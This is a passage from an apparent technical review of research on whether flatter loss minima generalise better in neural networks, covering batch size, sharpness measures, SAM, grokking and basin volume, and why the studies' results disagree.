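Researchers test the link between curvature and test performance in two ways. In a correlational study, they train many networks, measure the curvature at each solution and check whether the flatter networks do better on new data. Curvature may predict performance within that set of networks, but something else could be affecting both. In an intervention, they change the training method to reach flatter or sharper solutions and compare the results. This can show that the new method helps, but the method usually changes more than the curvature. Rescaling a ReLU network changes only the curvature, and it has no effect on test performance.

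### Batch size

Keskar, Mudigere and colleagues reported in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016) that training with large batches lowered performance on new data by up to 5%. The large-batch minima were also markedly sharper, meaning the loss rose quickly within a small neighbourhood of the weights. The proposed explanation, as summarised by Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry in *Train longer, generalize better* (2017), is that the noise in small-batch gradients pushes the weights out of sharp basins and towards flatter ones.

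Larger batches also mean fewer updates per pass through the data. With 50,000 images, a batch size of 250 gives 200 updates per pass, and a batch size of 5,000 gives ten. *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), a survey, describes experiments that eliminated the gap by adjusting the number of updates. Other experiments raised the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, after a gradual warm-up, and lost no accuracy on ImageNet with batches of up to 8,192 images. Having too few updates could explain the worse performance, so the original correlation does not show that sharpness caused it.

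### Correlations across many networks

*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) compared more than 40 generalisation measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks, systematically varying common training settings. According to Zhang and colleagues, measures based on flatness did better than those based on weight norms, margins or the course of optimisation, and the best was "PAC-Bayes flatness". This is 1/σ², where σ is the largest noise that can be added to every weight while the average training loss stays at or below 0.1. If the loss starts near zero and the quadratic approximation holds, 1/σ² is about five times the trace of the Hessian. It therefore depends on the sum of all the eigenvalues, and rescaling the weights can change it.

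These studies usually report Kendall's τ. For sharpness and the generalisation gap, τ is the share of network pairs in which the sharper network has the larger gap, minus the share in which it has the smaller gap. A τ of 0.5 means that the sharpness measure orders three quarters of the pairs correctly.

A measure can have a high average τ and still fail completely in some settings. If it orders every pair correctly in nine experimental settings and every pair incorrectly in the tenth, its average τ is 0.8. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues looked for such failures in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020), with 1.6 million ranking evaluations of 24 measures derived from those of Jiang and colleagues. Every measure had at least one setting in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change. Some were fairly robust in 90% of the settings for SVHN, a dataset of house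 numbers, but none was robust across both SVHN and CIFAR-10. *Position* (2025) also argues that many generalisation measures are fragile, and its tests include PAC-Bayes flatness.

In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues studied newer networks using measures unaffected by rescaling. Flatter networks did better in some restricted groups, such as ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with one combination of data augmentation (randomly altered training images) and mixup (blended pairs of images). The correlation disappeared when they compared all the networks together, and it was much weaker within groups of vision transformers. The networks they studied included 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet with different settings, and 72 classifiers fine-tuned from CLIP, a model trained on images and captions.

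Pooling networks trained in different ways can reverse the correlation between sharpness and test accuracy. Suppose two networks trained without data augmentation have sharpness 10 and 20 and test accuracies of 75% and 70%. Two others, trained with augmentation, have sharpness 100 and 200 and accuracies of 90% and 85%. The flatter network is more accurate within each group, but the sharper one is more accurate in all four comparisons between groups. Over the six pairs, Kendall's τ between sharpness and accuracy is +⅓.

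The findings from 2019 and 2023 can therefore both be correct for the networks each study examined. The 2023 study controlled for rescaling, so rescaling alone cannot explain the weak correlations.

### Rényi sharpness

Zhang and colleagues argue that earlier measures failed because they used too little of the spectrum. To test Rényi sharpness, their measure of how uneven one layer's eigenvalues are, they trained ResNets and a small vision transformer on three image datasets, varying the learning rate, batch size, optimiser and weight decay. The measure correlated more strongly with the gap between test and training loss than did the trace, PAC-Bayes flatness, the weight norm or the sharpness measures based on worst-case steps. The correlation also held in the collections of 56 and 72 networks, and in CIFAR-10 experiments with mixup and stronger augmentation.

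Rényi sharpness depends on the sum of λᵢ^α, so the order α determines which eigenvalues matter most. Suppose a layer has a million weights, with 100 eigenvalues of 10 and the rest equal to 0.000001. The small eigenvalues supply 76% of the sum at α = 0.5, but less than a millionth of it at α = 1.5. Although Rényi sharpness is defined over the whole spectrum, at higher orders it depends almost entirely on the outliers.

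Zhang and colleagues plotted the highest correlation they found across about 30 values of the order α that they considered numerically stable. They chose the step size for the worst-case measures in the same way, from 13 values. For a measure unrelated to the gap, τ across 56 networks would have a standard deviation of about 0.09, so the best of 30 attempts might reach 0.2 by chance. Selection alone could not produce a strong correlation, but it favours the measure with more candidate values. Some of this tuning may be unnecessary, since orders of 0.5 and 1.5 did well across tasks. Zhang and colleagues also proposed using the shape of the layer's spectrum to choose between orders below and above 1, and this rule matched the best order in 1,451 of 1,630 cases.

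The estimates used 15 Lanczos steps from each of 100 random vectors. Meterez and colleagues give a rule of thumb by which 15 steps resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/225 of the largest. That is enough for an order of 1.5, but an order of 0.5 gives considerable weight to smaller eigenvalues that the method cannot separate. The estimates also used the absolute values of negative eigenvalues.

In one study, sharper minima, as measured by the logarithm of the Hessian's determinant, had smaller generalisation gaps, contrary to the usual account of flat minima. This logarithm grows as the low-loss region shrinks in the quadratic approximation, and its correlation with the gap was between −0.20 and −0.61 on six tasks. But near-zero eigenvalues dominate the logarithm, so the result depends on the part of the spectrum that is hardest to estimate.

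The ResNets use ReLU, so these are spectra of the regular Hessian. The vision transformers use GELU, so rescaling their layers leaves Rényi sharpness only approximately unchanged.

### The two steps of sharpness-aware minimisation

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, designed a training method to find neighbourhoods where the loss is low throughout. Each update of sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) has two steps:

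1. Compute the gradient g at the current weights w, and move a distance ρ uphill to w + ρg/|g|.
2. Compute the gradient there, return to w, and take an ordinary descent step with the new gradient.

The loss x² + x²y² shows how SAM can lower curvature. Its valley along x = 0 gets flatter towards y = 0. At x = 0.01 and y = 3, the slope in the y direction is 2x²y = 0.0006. With ρ = 0.05, SAM's first step moves x to about 0.06, where the slope in y is 0.0216. SAM therefore moves towards the flatter part of the valley 36 times as fast as gradient descent with the same learning rate.

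SAM's uphill step follows the gradient, which often lies mostly along the outlier eigenvectors, so SAM should act mainly on the largest eigenvalues. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis in which SAM implicitly minimises the largest eigenvalue. They also compared SAM with Eigen-SAM, a variant that targets this eigenvalue more directly. The table gives average test accuracy on CIFAR-100 over five runs.

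| Network | SGD | SAM | Eigen-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 69.12% | 70.53% | 70.51% |
| ResNet-56 | 72.60% | 74.86% | 74.80% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 81.47% | 83.55% | 82.81% |

SAM improved accuracy by 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points. Every method ran for 200 passes through the data, but SAM used about twice as much computation as SGD because it computes two gradients per update. Foret and colleagues also reported gains on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and fine-tuning tasks, and found that SAM made networks more robust to wrong training labels.

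Eigen-SAM targets the largest eigenvalue more directly than SAM, but it did not improve accuracy further. If SAM helped only by reducing sharpness, Eigen-SAM should have done at least as well wherever it reached a lower largest eigenvalue. The accuracies alone do not show whether it reached one, so the comparison is only suggestive. Wen, Li and Ma give a stronger reason to doubt that explanation, having found that SAM can reach networks that generalise even where some of the flattest networks do not.

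### Regularised networks that were sharper and better

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, tested SAM, weight decay and data augmentation. For each of ten random seeds, every training method started from the same weights and used the data in the same order. The table gives average results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Training accuracy is the test accuracy plus the reported gap.

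| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness, κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100.0% | 72.0% | 0.03 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 100.0% | 72.1% | 0.07 | 60 |
| SAM | 100.0% | 79.4% | 0.11 | 75 |
| Augmentation | 99.0% | 88.6% | 3.9 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 97.7% | 90.8% | 5.6 | 4,971 |

A higher κ means a sharper minimum, despite the measure's name. The baseline network was the flattest by both measures and the least accurate. The most accurate network was the sharpest, and its confidence also matched its accuracy better. Mason-Williams and colleagues found the same general pattern in VGG networks and vision transformers, with some exceptions.

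SAM did not always make these networks flatter, although it is designed to. Test accuracy was 83.5% at ρ = 0.25, with a κ of 4,876, and 62.9% at ρ = 0.5, with a κ of 4,156. At ρ = 0.0025, the network was flatter than the baseline (κ was 22) and slightly more accurate, at 73.3%. Neither flatter nor sharper networks were consistently more accurate.

The measures in the table depend on a network's confidence as well as on what it has learned. If a two-class classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, doubling the last layer's weights raises that probability to about 0.9999 without changing any classification. The factor q(1 − q) falls 97-fold and the squared weights grow fourfold, so κ falls 24-fold. Controlling for rescaling does not prevent this, because rescaling leaves the probabilities unchanged.

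Differences in confidence probably explain much of the increase in κ. The baseline's average training loss was about 0.0001, so it gave the correct class a probability very close to 1 for almost every training image. The network trained with augmentation misclassified about 1% of its training images. Each misclassified image has a loss of at least ln 2, or 0.69, so the network's average loss was at least about 0.007, or 70 times the baseline's. The experiment refutes the claim that a lower κ always means better test performance, but it does not show that the sharper of two networks with the same training loss generalises better.

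The Fisher–Rao norm is even further from a Hessian measure. It multiplies each weight by the slope of the loss for that weight, so it uses only first derivatives and falls towards zero as the network fits each example. In another experiment, they trained networks on CIFAR-10 with some or all of the labels randomised, then measured every network on the original labels. With fully random labels, the Fisher–Rao norm rose from 0.03 to 283, but κ rose only from 34 to 47. The formula for κ does not contain the labels, so most of the increase in the Fisher–Rao norm reflects the large errors that these networks make on the original labels, which they did not learn.

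A simpler experiment avoids that problem. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained small networks to separate two concentric circles of points, then repeated this with the circles closer together. Both sharpness measures rose as the gap narrowed, although every network classified all the training and test points correctly. Sharpness can therefore reflect a task's difficulty without indicating poor generalisation.

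The ResNets and VGG networks use ReLU, and the vision transformers use GELU. This difference matters little for either measure, because κ uses derivatives of the loss only with respect to the last layer's weights, which come after all the activation functions, and the Fisher–Rao norm requires no second derivatives.

### Grokking and neural collapse

In grokking, a network fits its training data early but starts to do well on new data only much later. Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, used this delay to compare flatness with neural collapse, in which the inputs to the last layer form one tight cluster per class and the clusters are evenly spaced. They trained a two-layer transformer on modular arithmetic, with half the examples for training and half for testing. Clustering began while the network was still memorising. The relative flatness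 measure κ, which is lower for flatter minima, changed little until the network began to generalise, then fell sharply.

Timing alone does not establish a cause, so the researchers intervened on each property. In one experiment, they trained a ResNet-18 with a reward for loose clusters. Neural collapse did not develop, but accuracy and κ stayed about the same as in ordinary training. This is good evidence that a network can generalise without neural collapse.

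The other intervention rewarded a high κ. While the reward was in place, a ResNet's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed near 60%, compared with about 78% at best. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, a vision transformer reached 38% instead of 43%. When Han and colleagues removed the reward partway through training, accuracy recovered and κ fell from 2,210 to 1.9 on CIFAR-10 and from 22,213 to 313 on ImageNet. They conclude that relative flatness is necessary for good generalisation.

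That conclusion is too strong, because the reward for sharpness also keeps the network from becoming confident. Cross-entropy favours probabilities close to 1, where κ is small, so the two parts of the objective conflict, as Han and colleagues acknowledge. They also applied standard regularisation after removing the reward, which may have contributed to the recovery. They note that encouraging flatter minima does not substantially improve generalisation.

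Their theory linking the two properties also depends on confidence. They prove that neural collapse makes κ small when the last layer's weights are large. For ten classes whose cluster centres lie at distance 1 from their mean, raising the scale of those weights from 10 to 20 lowers their bound on κ from about 1.5 to 0.00009, without changing any classification.

The interventions used the simpler upper bound on κ, which can change when the network's predictions do not. Opazo repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment over five runs using this bound. Rewarding sharpness lowered test accuracy by 10.6 points on average, and accuracy rose by 11.9 points after the reward ended and the optimiser settings changed. The runs did not consistently reproduce grokking. No run both memorised the training data and fell ten points behind on the test data; three did only the first, and two did only the second.

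In modular addition, Opazo found no run with the required delay of 3,000 steps, although three runs had still not generalised when the experiment ended at 100,000 steps. In a separate test, shifting all output scores by the same amount kept the upper bound about 100 times higher during training but did not change when generalisation began in any of the five pairs of runs. The value of the bound therefore cannot determine when a network generalises. It is still unknown whether κ itself has to fall.

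### More training data, smaller basins

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, varied the amount of training data instead of the optimiser. They measured the volume of the region around the trained weights where the training loss stays below 0.1, counting only points connected to those weights by a straight line that stays inside the region. They estimated this volume by moving the weights in 500 random directions.

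Among networks measured on the same small set of MNIST images, those trained on that set alone had the largest volumes. Networks trained on the full dataset had much smaller volumes but were far more accurate on new images. A fully connected network reached 97.7% test accuracy when trained on all 60,000 images and 67.5% when trained on only 60. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-10. This is probably because a network trained on 60 images can fit them with wide margins, while one trained on 60,000 has to fit many others too.

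The volume also shrinks as training data increases when each network is measured on its own training set. On MNIST, the largest distance to the edge of the region was proportional to the number of examples to the power −0.18, so a thousandfold increase in data reduces that distance by a factor of about 3.6. For a network with about 235,000 weights, this reduces the volume by a factor of roughly 10 to the power 129,000. Errors in the volume estimate are small compared with this reduction.

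With the amount of data held fixed, Fan and colleagues found the more familiar pattern, in which larger volumes accompany better accuracy. Small batches led to larger volumes and better accuracy than large batches, as Keskar and colleagues' result would suggest. SAM increased both compared with ordinary training, though it raised accuracy on the full MNIST dataset by only 0.1 points. Adding wrongly labelled examples to the training set led to much smaller volumes and poor accuracy. A small volume can therefore result from either many correct examples or a few wrongly labelled ones.

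Measuring the volume does not require a second derivative, so it includes curvature that ReLU's kinks contribute over the distances tested. The volume is also less sensitive to rescaling than the largest eigenvalue. Fan and colleagues show that the estimated area is the same at every point on the valley ab = 1 of the two-weight network, because multiplying a and dividing b by the same number keeps straight lines straight and preserves area. In a larger network, the volume changes if the rescaling multiplies and divides unequal numbers of weights. Fan and colleagues therefore also scaled their random steps to the size of the weights in each layer, and the main result held with or without this adjustment.

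Their grokking results appear to contradict those of Han and colleagues. In a small fully connected network trained on modular arithmetic, the volume shrank steadily while test accuracy improved, meaning the solution became sharper by that measure. In the transformer, κ fell when generalisation began, meaning the solution became flatter. But the networks differed, and the volume covers all the weights over a finite distance, while κ covers only the last layer at a single point. Applying both measures to the same training run would show whether the results actually conflict.

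### Why the results differ

None of these studies simply measures the Hessian's largest eigenvalue and compares it with test accuracy. The table lists what they measure instead.

| Study | Measure | Part of the curvature | Control for rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keskar and colleagues | Rise in loss close to the minimum | Mainly the steepest directions | Not complete |
| Jiang and colleagues | PAC-Bayes flatness, among over 40 | Sum of all eigenvalues, approximately | None for this measure |
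| Zhang and colleagues | Rényi sharpness | Spectrum of one layer, weighted by α | Whole layers |
| Mason-Williams and colleagues | κ and Fisher–Rao norm | Last layer's trace; first derivatives only | Whole layers for κ, single units too for Fisher–Rao |
| Han and colleagues | Upper bound on κ | Last layer only | Whole layers |
| Fan and colleagues | Volume of the low-loss region | All weights, over a finite distance | Steps scaled to the weights |

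Studies disagree partly because they measure flatness differently. A change in training can shrink the outlier eigenvalues and enlarge the bulk, which would lower the sharpness but could raise the trace. κ covers only the last layer, and Rényi sharpness can fall even when all the eigenvalues grow.

The link between flatness and test performance also depends on what was varied between the networks. Flatter networks tended to do better when Fan and colleagues changed only the batch size or optimiser, and worse when they changed the amount of data. In the experiments of Mason-Williams and colleagues, data augmentation made networks sharper and more accurate. Augmentation makes the training images more varied, so its effect may resemble that of adding data.

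Studies also define good performance differently. Zhang and colleagues use the gap between training and test loss, which grows when a network is confidently wrong, while Mason-Williams and colleagues report the gap in accuracy and the test accuracy. These measures can change by very different amounts. On the 200-class TinyImageNet dataset, data augmentation cut the accuracy gap from 49.6 to 20.0 points but raised test accuracy only from 50.3% to 50.8%. The gap narrowed mainly because training accuracy fell from about 100% to 71%.

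Comparing networks at the same training loss would remove much of the effect of confidence. Zhang and colleagues instead stopped training after a fixed number of passes through the data, which lets the loss vary between networks. With cross-entropy, a network that fits its training data less closely, whether because of augmentation, a large ρ in SAM or too little training, will usually look sharper for that reason alone.
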